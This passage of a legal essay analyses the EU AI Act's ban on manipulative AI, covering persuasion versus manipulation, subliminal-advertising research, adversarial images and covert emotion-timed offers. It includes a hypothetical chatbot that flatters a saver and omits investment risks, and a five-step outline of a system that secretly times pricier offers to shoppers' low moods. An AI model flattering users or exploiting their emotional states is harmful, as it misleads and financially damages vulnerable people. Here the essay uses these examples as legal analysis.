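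### Recommendations and personalised advertising

As an example of persuasion, the European Commission describes in paragraph 128 of the guidelines an AI system that makes personalised recommendations using transparent algorithms, the user's preferences and controls that the user can adjust. A system that uses imperceptible images to push people towards particular choices is manipulative.

Most real recommendation systems are somewhere in between. An online bookshop may tell customers that it recommends novels based on their past purchases, and let them switch this off, without mentioning that it puts the books with the highest profit margin first. Because the bookshop has not explained all of the system's objectives, it does not strictly meet the Commission's description of persuasion. But the ban does not apply, because the worst likely result is that a customer buys an unwanted novel.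 If a broker used the same design to put its most profitable and riskiest investments at the top of a list for inexperienced savers, the hidden aim could matter a great deal, because the customers could lose their savings.

Recital 29 also provides that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not "in themselves" harmful manipulation, so personalisation alone does not bring an advertisement under the ban. In paragraph 133, the European Commission explains that AI-personalised advertising is not inherently manipulative if it does not use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that subvert people's autonomy or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. This explanation is close to circular, and it gives advertisers little help in judging when matching a customer's preferences becomes exploiting a weakness.

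The guidelines' other examples help a little. The Commission counts tailored messages as manipulation if they influence the person enough to cause significant harm, and it counts a system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions to time its offers as manipulative. A travel company that shows mountain hotels to someone who has been searching for hiking boots uses personal data only to guess what that person wants. A lender might instead use spending records to find the day on which someone is most likely to panic about an unpaid bill, and offer an expensive loan that morning. The lender is using the data to find out when the person will judge badly.

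Whether the lender's customer could still make an informed decision depends on whom the authority uses as its standard. Cohen had pointed out that neither an average person nor the particular customer is a satisfactory standard. The European Commission uses both in paragraph 81 of its guidelines. An authority usually considers the average individual in the group that the system targets, but where the manipulation is highly personalised, it may look at the effect on specific people. This is sensible, since a message built around one person's fear of debt may not affect the average borrower. The average person need not be perfectly rational. The guidelines cite *Compass Banca*, a 2024 judgment in which the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions.

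The remaining marker, compliance with other law, gives advertisers something more definite to check. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a large social network needs users' consent before it personalises advertising with data about what they do elsewhere online. The European Commission infers that systems that meet such standards are more likely to be persuading lawfully, and that systems that circumvent them are likely to be manipulating people. The first inference is weaker, because a user who accepts personalised advertising has agreed to a use of data and may not know that the system will look for moments of weakness.

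This marker also makes the persuasion test depend on laws that can change. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would prohibit online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, whereas the existing rule on dark patterns covers only online platforms (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Under the proposal, vulnerability could also arise from someone's personal circumstances (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026). If Parliament and the Council agree to the proposal, some designs that now pass as lawful persuasion would also count against a company under the AI Act.

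The proposal is more modest on personalised advertising itself. It would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data, such as health data. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the article on advertising does not include it. An adult whom a lender targets because of their money worries would have to rely on the proposal's more general rules, or on Article 5(1)(a) if the harm were serious enough.

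### Accurate answers that mislead

True statements can mislead, even though accuracy looks like the easiest marker to apply. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) criticises regulators for treating accuracy as the main remedy for the faults of language models. It describes an "accuracy paradox" in which users check a system less when it sounds more reliable, and more easily accept answers that are one-sided, oversimplified or designed to please. The argument is conceptual and does not depend on how often this happens.

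For example, a saver asks a chatbot whether to move a pension into the shares of a single company. The chatbot's figures for the company's growth are correct, so checking them would reveal nothing wrong. But it leaves out the danger of relying on one company and suggests that experts agree, because the saver has sounded enthusiastic and agreement pleases users. The saver invests everything and loses most of it.

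The guidelines deal with this better than a simple accuracy test would. Under paragraph 128, information must be relevant as well as accurate, and under paragraph 79, an informed decision requires knowledge of the risks. Paragraph 80 cites the Court of Justice's consumer protection case law, under which accurate information may still be misleading if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. The Commission's definition of deceptive techniques covers "false or misleading information", so the saver's chatbot could qualify.

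Li and colleagues use "hallucination" broadly enough to include flattery and a false impression of consensus. That suits their argument, but it would be unwise to read the guidelines that way, because the Commission's leniency towards incidental hallucination is meant for fabricated or factually incorrect output. If the word also covered flattering or one-sided answers, providers could claim the same leniency for a much wider range of misleading behaviour.

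Probably nobody planned the answer that the saver received, but Article 5 includes the words "or the effect", so lack of intent is no defence on the question of distortion. The European Commission confirms in paragraph 83 that intent is sufficient but not necessary, and the consumer-law model in paragraph 80 supports this reading. The provider's better argument is that the chatbot's manipulation was incidental and that the company had taken suitable precautions. That argument would be weaker against a charge of deception, provided the court shares the Commission's view that deceptive techniques need not be purposeful.

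### Where the test conflicts with itself

The European Commission writes that manipulation involves covert techniques "in most cases", which leaves room for open manipulation. Recital 29 also leaves room for it by mentioning people who are aware of a technique but cannot resist it. Yet when the Commission explains in paragraph 130 why manipulation takes away free choice, it mentions only that people are unaware of the techniques or their impact.

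A trading app might state plainly that its assistant congratulates customers after every trade to get them to trade more. A customer with a gambling problem reads and understands this but keeps trading until their money is gone. Under paragraph 68, which follows the recital, the customer may have been manipulated even though the company disclosed the technique and its aim. If manipulation instead requires a lack of awareness, the customer was not manipulated, unless the company failed to explain how strongly the praise would affect people like them. The paragraph 68 reading is more convincing, because the persuasion test also requires that people be able to make "free and autonomous choices". A company should not be able to escape the ban just by describing its methods in a notice.

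Manipulation that people can see is not necessarily open, because its purpose may be hidden. García Majado's *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* illustrates perceptible manipulation with a chatbot that gets people to reveal their passwords. The victims read every word the chatbot writes but do not know why it is asking. The trading app is a better test of whether the ban covers open manipulation, because its customer knows the app's purpose.

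The benefit marker fits ordinary commerce poorly. The European Commission writes in paragraph 129 that manipulation "often" benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion aligns the interests and benefits of both parties. The word "often" makes the first claim reasonable, but the second claim is unqualified. A furniture shop's chatbot may give truthful reasons for buying a EUR 2,000 sofa to a customer who would have been just as happy with one at EUR 900. The shop gains and the customer overspends, but this is lawful selling, which recital 29 protects. The stop-smoking chatbot serves its users' interests but works by subliminal techniques. Sorting systems by who benefits would misclassify both chatbots. The marker is more useful as a reason to investigate, for instance when a company earns most from customers who later regret their purchases.

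The Commission also gives conflicting advice about how narrowly to read the ban. It gives two reasons for a narrow reading in paragraph 57, but only the first, the high fines, supports one. The second, that violations "interfere the most with the freedoms of others", supports a broad reading.

Under paragraph 93 of the guidelines, the assessment of harm should be comprehensive and include "systemic, indirect adverse impacts" as well as immediate ones. The European Commission bases this partly on Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, on environmental policy. Environmental law deals with harm that builds up slowly and spreads, so the analogy has some appeal for AI systems that influence millions of people. It fits less well with a prohibition that carries heavy fines, because companies need to know in advance what they may not do.

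One way to reconcile the two paragraphs is to read the techniques narrowly and the harm broadly. An authority would need solid proof that a system manipulated or deceived people, but could then count all the consequences, including those for people who never used it. But because the four conditions apply together, a broader view of harm still widens the ban, although under paragraph 91 many trivial losses are not enough to make a practice prohibited.

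## Images and sounds too brief or faint to notice

An image flashed too quickly for viewers to notice is subliminal even under the narrowest definition. The technique became famous through a faked study, and later experiments have found effects that are mostly small, short-lived or hard to repeat. These limited effects make the ban's other conditions hard to prove.

### Vicary's cinema and the advertising ban

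On 12 September 1957, the American market researcher James Vicary held a press conference about an experiment at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, he claimed that for six weeks he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen during the film *Picnic*, for three milliseconds every five seconds. He said popcorn sales had risen by 58% and soda sales by 18%.

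Other researchers tried to repeat the result and failed. Five years later Vicary admitted that the experiment had been "a gimmick", and Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* quotes him conceding that his data were "too small to be meaningful". By then the United Kingdom, Australia and the main association of American broadcasters had banned subliminal advertising.

Radel-Cormann's note on the guidelines, *Prohibited AI practices* (2025), points out that Article 9 of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive similarly prohibits subliminal techniques in commercial communications. The European Commission cites the directive in paragraph 65 of the guidelines as an existing ban on stimuli too brief or subtle to notice.

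The directive is much easier to enforce than Article 5(1)(a), because it requires no proof that the technique worked or hurt anyone. A television channel that flashed Vicary's slogans during an advertisement would break it even if the slogans had no effect on viewers. The AI Act also applies only if an AI system deploys the technique, so it doesn't cover an editor who splices a slogan into a film by hand. But the Act does cover techniques used outside advertising, for instance in a game or a health app.

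### How laboratories test whether people saw something

Psychologists call a stimulus that may influence a later response a "prime". They often hide a prime by masking it, which means showing it very briefly and immediately replacing it with another image that stops the viewer from making it out. In *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain*, Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues (2009) showed a logo for 10 milliseconds, then a jumble of pieces cut from two logos for another 10.

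Researchers then have to check that the prime went unnoticed. They can use a subjective test, in which the prime counts as subliminal if people report that they saw nothing. In an objective test, people have to say which of two primes appeared, and the prime counts as subliminal only if they do no better than chance. Researchers often express this performance as d′, a measure of how well someone tells stimuli apart, which is zero for pure guessing.

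The two tests can give opposite results. *New methods, old questions*, a review of the field, describes a classic experiment in which people compared pressures on their fingers. They judged the difference better than chance even when they reported no awareness of it. Their perception was unconscious by the subjective test but conscious by the objective test, because they did better than chance. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* notes that researchers commonly regard the objective test as more conservative.

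Article 5 refers to techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" without specifying a test. Suppose a shopper reports seeing nothing in a video but, when pressed, correctly guesses the flashed brand 60% of the time. A subjective test, based on what the shopper reports, suits the Act's purpose better than one based on guesses, because someone who can only guess vaguely still cannot examine or resist the influence. A provider could reply that self-reports are unreliable. Bermúdez and colleagues point out that some people need more confidence than others before they report having seen something. What people notice also varies, as Cohen had objected, so the same flash may be subliminal for one viewer and plainly visible to another.

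Researchers can adjust for such differences in a laboratory. In *The Subliminal Threshold Estimation Procedure (STEP)*, Elbaz, Yaron and Mudrik (2025) offer a method for calibrating stimuli to the threshold of awareness. A company showing an ordinary video has less control. At 25 frames per second, an image stays on screen for at least 40 milliseconds, and Bermeitinger and colleagues cite experiments in which some participants could detect primes shown for 17 milliseconds.

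Poor statistics can also make influence appear unconscious. Researchers have often tested whether participants could see the primes, discarded those who could, and looked for an effect in the rest. But a short visibility test is imprecise, so some who remained may have seen the primes but scored badly. *How (not) to demonstrate unconscious priming* (2024) concludes that many past experiments, including its authors' own, fall short of good practice, which casts doubt on earlier claims.

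### What hidden brand names do to people's choices

By the 1990s, the evidence suggested that hidden advertising messages had almost no effect. In *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising*, Trappey combined the results of existing experiments and found a correlation of 0.0585 between the messages and people's choices. The messages therefore accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in choices (the square of the correlation).

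Hidden sounds did no better in a 1991 experiment that Scientific American describes. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues gave 237 people cassettes of classical music with hidden messages meant to improve either memory or self-confidence, and deliberately mislabelled half the cassettes. After five weeks of daily listening, the messages had improved neither, but people believed they had got better at whatever they expected the cassette to help with.

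Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus revived the subject in *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies* (2006). Earlier experiments had found that hidden words could make people thirstier without making them prefer cola. The researchers suspected that Coca-Cola was too familiar for a hidden word to make any difference, so they chose Lipton Ice, an iced tea that was few people's favourite.

In the first experiment, participants did a visual task while "Lipton Ice" flashed on the screen 25 times, for 23 milliseconds each. A control group got the meaningless string "Npeic Tol". Everyone then chose between Lipton Ice and a mineral water. The brand name made people more likely to choose the iced tea, but only if they were thirsty.

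In the second experiment, the researchers gave half the participants something salty to make them thirsty. Among the thirsty participants, more than 80% of the brand-name group chose Lipton Ice, against 30% of the control group. Scientific American also reports that among participants who were not thirsty, about half of the brand-name group chose it, against 20% of the control group. That difference fits poorly with the conclusion that the prime works only on thirsty people.

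Bermeitinger and colleagues saw two other weaknesses: Karremans and colleagues had used separate participants to check whether the prime was visible, and had measured a choice on a screen rather than what people consumed. They therefore hid a logo in a computer game, counted how many dextrose pills of two invented brands the players ate during breaks, and tested whether those same players could recognise the logo. Of the 61 students in the analysis, only tired ones ate more of the brand whose logo had flashed up.

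Later experiments found further limits to the effect. In 2011 Karremans, Stroebe and two colleagues found it only in thirsty people who liked Lipton Ice but did not drink it regularly. Bustin, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, found that a hidden "Red Bull" brand name slightly increased people's preference for the drink on average, but had no effect on those with little interest in new and intense experiences. The British Psychological Society reports an experiment with 173 students in which telling people about the hidden brand name beforehand protected them from its influence. If that holds generally, a company that openly announces its hidden messages would gain much less from them.

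A more recent attempt to repeat the basic finding failed. *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, a 2024 conference abstract by Huestegge, describes two experiments. The first, with 230 people, gave some signs of an effect. The second, with 146, concentrated on thirsty people, in whom the effect should have been strongest, and found none. A sample of that size could miss a small effect, but it should have detected a difference as large as 80% versus 30%.

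Timing is another reason for doubt. Bermúdez and colleagues cite research in which subliminal stimuli tended to leave no trace after a tenth of a second, which is hard to reconcile with an effect on which drink someone chooses after the task. Even on the more optimistic account in Scientific American, the message has to come shortly before the decision and fit what the person already wants. According to the article, hidden messages on television are unlikely to affect a shopping trip days later.

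### Image changes designed to fool neural networks

AI offers a newer way to influence what people see. A photograph of an elephant can be altered so slightly that people still see an elephant, but a neural network that classifies images labels it a clock. To make such "adversarial" images, researchers calculate how each pixel affects the network's answer and adjust the pixels to favour the wrong one. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reported that such images also misled people who saw them only briefly.

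Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether smaller changes would affect people who could look for as long as they liked. They ran three such experiments, each with almost 400 participants, who saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side. In one experiment, the photograph showed neither a cat nor a truck, but the researchers had altered one version to look more like a cat to a neural network and the other to look more like a truck. A participant might have been asked which of two pictures of an omelette was more like a cat.

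Each colour in a pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255. When the researchers changed these values by at most 2 levels, participants chose the predicted image 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that had played no part in making the images chose it 85.3% of the time. People's bias towards the predicted image grew with larger changes, averaging roughly 5 to 7 percentage points across changes of 2 to 16 levels. Participants answered differently about the same pair when asked which was more like a truck, so they were not simply picking the clearer picture.

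The effect is reliable but small, and the task was designed to reveal it. The photograph gave participants no real reason to choose either version, so a faint signal could sway their choice. When participants had to classify a single altered image, they made relatively few mistakes, even with changes of 16 levels. A customer comparing two phones also has prices and reviews to consider, and a faint pattern in a product photo would have to compete with those.

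Veerabadran and colleagues worry about scale because software can produce such images automatically, and an effect that is weak in individuals may be reliable across a population. They suggest that such images might make a politician look more trustworthy, but did not test this. Follow-up research has not settled the matter. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that images from common attack methods fool both people and neural networks, but people may notice a change large enough to make them misidentify an object. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) studies changes too small for people to notice. It uses existing brain scans and models of how the brain responds to faces, bodies and scenes, so it does not show whether such changes alter anyone's decisions.

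Adversarial images can also be hard to classify, because the stimulus may be visible while the way it works is hidden. Viewers may notice some grain in a picture and take it for poor image quality, without realising that it biases them towards a particular answer. This technique is not subliminal under the narrow definition, because people can see the stimulus, but it is under the Commission's wider reading, because they do not know how it works.

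### What the guidelines count as subliminal

Paragraph 65 gives seven examples of subliminal techniques. In five of them, people do not notice the stimulus itself: text or images flashed briefly during a video, quiet or masked speech, faint physical sensations, images hidden inside other images, and cues that the senses cannot detect under normal conditions. The last description cannot be entirely literal, because a sound that does not register in the body at all cannot influence anyone. The cue must be strong enough to have an effect while still escaping notice.

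The other two examples, misdirection and temporal manipulation, can work even when nothing is too brief or faint to notice. A travel site might put a flashing countdown beside the price and mention a non-refundable deposit in grey text underneath. A gambling app might hide the phone's clock and shorten each round, so that two hours feel like one. The traveller could read the grey text and the gambler could look at a watch, but they don't notice how the design steers their attention or their sense of time.

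This difference affects what an authority has to prove. An investigator can find a hidden image by examining the video file, and masking experiments help show whether viewers could have noticed it. These experiments are of little use against the travel site, where the investigator needs evidence of what customers looked at and what they overlooked. The travel site cannot defend itself by citing failed attempts to influence people with hidden brand names. It would do better to argue that a reasonably observant customer would have seen the deposit.

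Paragraph 66 adds the example of a game controlled through headgear that detects brain activity. In the example, an AI system secretly trains the player's brain to reveal sensitive information, such as bank details. *Subliminal Probing for Private Information via EEG-Based BCI Devices* (2013) tested a similar attack on 27 people, using headsets that record electrical activity in the brain. An attacker who showed images too briefly to notice and measured the brain's response could reduce the uncertainty about a person's private information by more than 20%. For a four-digit PIN, a 20% reduction would be like narrowing 10,000 equally likely codes to about 1,600.

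The example fits the ban less well than the European Commission suggests. Theft of bank details can cause significant harm, but Article 5(1)(a) also requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. An involuntary brain response is not a decision. An authority might argue that the player decided to continue the game, but it would have to show that the hidden technique caused that decision. Data protection law is better suited to the secret collection of information.

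### A shopping video with flashed images

In paragraph 124, the European Commission writes that a system using "rapid image flashes to influence purchasing decisions" may fall under the ban because the manipulation is subliminal. The Commission does not assess the ban's other conditions there. Suppose an online shop's AI system produces product videos and has learned from sales data to insert a brand's logo for a single frame every few seconds.

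The technique is the easiest part to prove, since an inspector can check the video frame by frame. The shop could argue that people noticed the logo, and some people probably would notice it. In the 2000 American presidential campaign, a Republican advertisement showed the word "rats" for 30 milliseconds before the rest of "bureaucrats decide" appeared. Viewers must have spotted it, because television stations soon withdrew the advertisement.

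Distortion is harder to prove. In paragraph 82, the Commission treats flashing cues in a chatbot's advertisements as proof of an objective to distort behaviour, because they are a design feature with no other purpose. But authorities must still establish the causal link. Under paragraph 84, they have to assess the likely effect using "existing scientific knowledge and methods" and any information about the system's real-life impact. The shop can therefore defend itself by citing research that suggests its technique does not work.

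Its sales data might undermine that defence. Suppose the shop showed 500,000 visitors a plain video and another 500,000 the video with the logo, and 2.0% of the first group and 2.1% of the second bought the product. Chance would rarely produce such a gap in groups this large, so the logo probably caused about 500 extra purchases. That is good evidence that some people bought something they otherwise wouldn't have, even if nobody can tell which of the 10,500 buyers they were.

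The evidence that the video "appreciably" impaired anyone's ability to decide is weaker. The logo changed the behaviour of about one visitor in a thousand, while authorities usually consider the average person in the targeted group. They would have a stronger case if the system had picked out especially susceptible people. The shop could also compare the logo to music in a supermarket. Scientific American describes an experiment in which shoppers bought more French wine when the store played French accordion music and more German wine when it played a German brass band, although very few could say afterwards whether they had heard music. If a court accepted the comparison, it would probably regard the logo as a minor influence.

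The requirement of significant harm is the largest obstacle to applying the ban. The effect on each individual must be significant, so the requirement is not met if five hundred people each buy an unwanted kettle. An expensive loan or a risky investment could do enough damage, but people usually have time to think about such decisions, and the experiments on drinks and dextrose provide no evidence that a hidden image can determine them. Severe harm does not make the causal link easier to prove either. American courts dismissed lawsuits in which parents blamed backward messages in Ozzy Osbourne's music for their children's suicides, because there was too little evidence that such messages worked.

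The ban is more likely to apply where someone already has a strong craving and can act on it immediately. For example, a delivery app might flash a brand of vodka at a customer who has stopped drinking. If the experiments with thirsty and tired people are right, a customer with a craving would be unusually susceptible, and a relapse can cause serious and lasting harm. But the app's provider could argue that the craving caused the order, and the authority would have to show that the customer would probably not have ordered without the flashed image.

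## Hidden emotion reading that drives compulsive buying

In paragraph 129 of the guidelines, the European Commission compares two systems that read customers' emotions. The first does so openly to give customers better support, and the Commission counts it as persuasion. The second secretly infers how shoppers feel and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation but does not call it illegal. Most affected shoppers would pay slightly too much for an item such as a jacket, which is not significant harm.

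The harm can be far greater for compulsive buyers, who have a recurring urge to buy that they find hard to resist, even when buying puts them in debt. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Aniko Maraz, Mark Griffiths and Zsolt Demetrovics estimated that about 5% of adults are compulsive buyers. A system that detects when customers are easiest to sell to may well single out these people, whether or not anyone intended it.

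### How the system finds its moment

An online clothes shop could build such a system in five steps:

1. The app collects signals, such as the time of day, how fast a customer scrolls, how often they return to the same product and what they type to the shop's assistant. With access to a camera or microphone, it could add the customer's face and voice.
2. A model turns the signals into an estimate of the customer's state, for example a 70% chance that they are upset.
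3. The system waits until the estimate passes a certain level.
4. It then shows an offer chosen for that moment.
5. It records whether the customer bought anything and adjusts its estimates, its timing and its choice of offers.

A shop gains from reading a customer's mood because mood can change which offer brings in the most money. For example, a calm customer might have a 4% chance of buying a jacket for EUR 80 and a 1% chance of buying one for EUR 200. Showing her the cheaper jacket then brings in EUR 3.20 on average, and showing her the more expensive one brings in EUR 2. When she is upset, her chances of buying rise to 6% and 5%, and the averages rise to EUR 4.80 and EUR 10. The system therefore waits until she is upset to show her the more expensive jacket.

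A system rewarded only for revenue can learn that customers who scroll quickly at two in the morning buy expensive things, without anyone labelling the pattern as sadness. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It classes these systems as high-risk, and Article 50 requires deployers to inform the people exposed to them. A shop that uses only clicks and past purchases avoids those duties but is still subject to the Act's ban on manipulation, which applies to any AI system.

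Software is not especially good at reading emotions. Recital 44 of the Act notes serious concerns about the scientific basis of such systems, partly because people express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations. But a system can label an emotion wrongly and still predict when a customer will buy. If it mistakes boredom for sadness, and bored customers buy more, an offer timed to the supposed sadness works just as well. This weakens an argument a shop might make in its defence, that a system that misreads its customers cannot have manipulated them.

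### What the shopper can see

The shopper sees a jacket, a price and perhaps an accurate description, and she knows that the shop wants to sell her something. She does not know that the shop has been estimating her mood, that it held the offer back until she was upset, or that it would have shown her a cheaper jacket at lunchtime. Of the four things that may be hidden from a person, the main one hidden here is how the influence works.

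This system is harder to investigate than a video with flashed images because the advertisement looks the same at noon and at two in the morning, and an inspector who examines it will find nothing wrong. The evidence is in the shop's records of what it measured, when it decided to show the offer, and what it rewarded the system for.

The technique fits the Commission's description of purposeful manipulation because it exploits a situation that makes someone easier to influence. It also fits the broad definition of a subliminal technique. It is not deceptive if everything in the advertisement is true. If the system learned the timing by itself, the shop could argue that the manipulation was incidental, but this would be hard to defend if the system's only task was to find the most profitable moment.

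The ban does not make it illegal to notice that a customer is in a good mood, and a shop could object that good sales staff have always read their customers' faces. But the customer can see a sales assistant watching her, and can walk away. The assistant does not remember every purchase she has made in three years, and cannot follow her home and wait until she is alone and tired. A privacy notice that mentions "personalised offers" does not disclose that the shop is waiting for an evening when she feels low, so her decision is still not an informed one in the Commission's sense.

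The Commission does not treat every use of hidden emotional data as dangerous. Its example in paragraph 134 is a music platform that infers listeners' moods and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely because people are only listening to music. The clothes shop might infer moods in the same way, so the legal difference depends on what each company does with the result.

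### The evidence that such selling works

The best-known evidence of a company's interest in emotional targeting is a document from Facebook's Australian office, which *The Australian* revealed in May 2017. According to the newspaper, two executives wrote it for a large bank and described how Facebook could work out from posts, photos and other activity when teenagers felt "insecure", "worthless" or in need of a confidence boost. Facebook replied that it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state. It said the research used anonymous and aggregated data to analyse how people express themselves, but admitted that the work had not followed its review process.

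The document is evidence for the first two steps, collecting signals and inferring a state, but not for the sale. In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had gone further. She said it could identify when a teenage girl deleted a selfie, and that advertisers could use the moment to show her a beauty product. Meta, Facebook's parent company, rejected her testimony as false. Even if she is right, her account doesn't establish how many girls bought something as a result.

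Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues measured purchases in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017). They used Facebook likes to find audiences that were probably extraverted or introverted, then showed them a beauty retailer's advertisements, some matched to the audience's personality and others not. The campaign reached more than 3 million people and led to 390 purchases. People were about one and a half times as likely to buy when the advertisement matched their personality.

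The percentage is large, but only about one person in 8,000 bought anything. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson questioned the study's design in a published reply. Facebook's software shows each advertisement to the people most likely to respond rather than to a random part of the audience, so different advertisements may reach different kinds of people. Those who saw the matching advertisement may therefore have been readier to buy from the start. Matz and colleagues answered that this was very unlikely to explain their results, but a randomised experiment would have removed the doubt. The study also concerned personality, which changes slowly, whereas the Commission's example depends on a passing mood.

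The evidence on dark patterns is stronger. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered almost 2,000 American adults a dubious identity theft protection plan and randomly varied how hard it was to refuse. When people could simply accept or decline, 11.3% accepted. A mild version labelled acceptance as "recommended" and put the refusal behind a button for other options, and 25.8% accepted. An aggressive version also made people sit through several screens of warnings and answer a confusing question, and 41.9% accepted.

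The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild version produced little resentment, so a company could use it without losing many customers. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild version. Luguri and Strahilevitz assigned people to the versions at random, so the design almost certainly caused the difference in acceptance rates. But everyone could see the buttons and warnings. If visible obstacles can more than double the number of people who accept a poor offer, hidden timing might also have a large effect, but the experiment did not test that.

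AI assistants make it easier to hide the selling itself. Brian Tang, Kaiwen Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its answers, and tested it on 179 people (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024). The participants had trouble noticing the advertisements and preferred the answers that contained them. The experiment tested what people noticed and liked, so it doesn't show that they would have spent more. It does suggest that an authority should not expect many complaints from victims of such advertising.

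No public study covers all five steps, from reading a shopper's mood to a harmful purchase, so an authority would depend on the company's own data. Shops that test their software often keep a comparison group. If customers in that group received the same offers at random times, the authority could measure the effect of the timing by comparing their spending with that of other customers.

### The average consumer

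The Act's test of material distortion comes from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's main law against unfair selling. The directive bans misleading and aggressive practices. Under its general clause, a practice is also unfair if it falls short of professional diligence (the skill and care that people may reasonably expect of a trader) and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's behaviour.

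The average consumer is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". This is a legal standard rather than a statistical one, so an authority need not prove that the practice misled a certain percentage of customers. The standard is meant to protect people without treating them as helpless, but it fits poorly with research on how people actually decide. This mismatch was the issue in *Compass Banca*, the 2024 judgment on cognitive biases.

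Compass Banca, an Italian bank, offered personal loan customers insurance policies at the same time as the loan, some of them unrelated to it. Italy's competition authority regarded this as an aggressive practice because the joint offer could make customers think they had to take both products. Psychologists call this a framing effect, meaning that the way a choice is presented changes how people see it. The Court of Justice accepted that such biases can matter, but did not accept that offering a loan and an unrelated policy together is always aggressive, or even always unfair.

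The judgment helps an authority act against a shop that times its offers to customers' emotions, since the shop can't defend itself simply by saying that a sensible customer would have ignored the offer. But the authority still has to show that the timing was likely to distort decisions in that case. All advertising makes some use of people's biases, and the Court did not ban that.

Personalised manipulation is also harder to judge by its effect on an average person. The Italian bank's customers all received similar offers, so a court could ask how an average person would react to them, but the clothes shop treats each customer differently. If 95 out of 100 customers ignore its late-night offers and five spend far too much, the average customer is unaffected, even though the system worked as designed.

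An authority could deal with this by choosing the right group under paragraph 81, namely the customers whose score is high enough to trigger the clothes shop's offer. The average member of that group is unusually easy to sell to, because the software selected people for that reason. The shop would struggle to argue that the group is artificial, because its own software created it. If this approach failed, the authority could still examine the effect on a specific person.

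*Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for an updated definition of the average consumer. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights, argues that the usual division between average and vulnerable consumers no longer works online. Anyone may become vulnerable through money worries, exhaustion, distress or loneliness, she argues, and companies can observe this and adapt to it. The clothes shop's customer fits this description well, since she may shop carefully on most days.

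### A million small losses and one large one

Suppose the clothes shop's system leads each of a million customers to spend EUR 12 they would not otherwise have spent, a total loss of EUR 12 million. In another shop, a similar system affects just one person, a compulsive buyer who spends an extra EUR 9,000 in a year. She borrows the money, and most of the clothes stay in their packaging until it is too late to return them.

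The first shop has taken more than 1,300 times as much money as the second, but its practice falls outside the ban because a loss of EUR 12 does not meet the individual threshold in paragraph 91. The second shop's practice may be banned because Article 5(1)(a) covers significant harm to a single person.

Paragraph 92, which makes the number of victims relevant, is compatible with this if an authority applies the two paragraphs in order, first asking whether each person's loss is serious and then considering how many people suffered a serious loss. If the estimate of 5% holds for the shop, about 50,000 of a million customers would be compulsive buyers. If one in a hundred of them lost EUR 9,000, there would be 500 victims and a total loss of EUR 4.5 million. This scale would count heavily against the shop, but the other customers' EUR 12 would still add nothing to the harm.

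The law can also be read another way. Article 5(1)(a) also covers significant harm to a "group of persons", and a loss of EUR 12 million is significant for a group by any ordinary standard. If every member of the group must also suffer significant harm individually, the reference to groups adds little. A consumer organisation could make this argument in court, where the guidelines are not binding. The Commission's reading is still more likely to succeed, because the alternative would apply the Act's highest fines to almost any misleading sales technique that a large company used on enough people.

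One person's losses over time also count together, unlike the combined losses of different people. Someone who spends an unwanted EUR 12 every day loses EUR 4,380 in a year. The person's situation matters too, since losing EUR 9,000 may ruin someone on a low wage but only inconvenience a millionaire. Some losses can be reversed. EU law lets consumers return most online purchases within 14 days, which helps someone who regrets buying a jacket the next morning but not someone who keeps buying for months.

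The second shop might argue that it could not have foreseen the harm to one customer in a million, and that argument could work once. Under paragraph 94, authorities ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable precautions. Because its system learns from purchases, the shop has a record of them and can easily find a customer whose spending has quadrupled since the timed offers began. It could then cap those offers or stop them. If it keeps sending them because she is one of its best customers, it has no good defence on either question.

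Most unfair selling resembles what the first shop did. BEUC estimates the financial harm from unfair digital practices at EUR 7.9 billion or more a year, or about EUR 18 per person in the EU. In a similar American case, Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay USD 2.5 billion to settle charges that it had enrolled people in Prime subscriptions without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Of this, USD 1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, or about USD 43 each. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing. An AI system that did the same thing in Europe would probably fall under consumer law rather than the AI Act.

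### An online casino that times its bonuses

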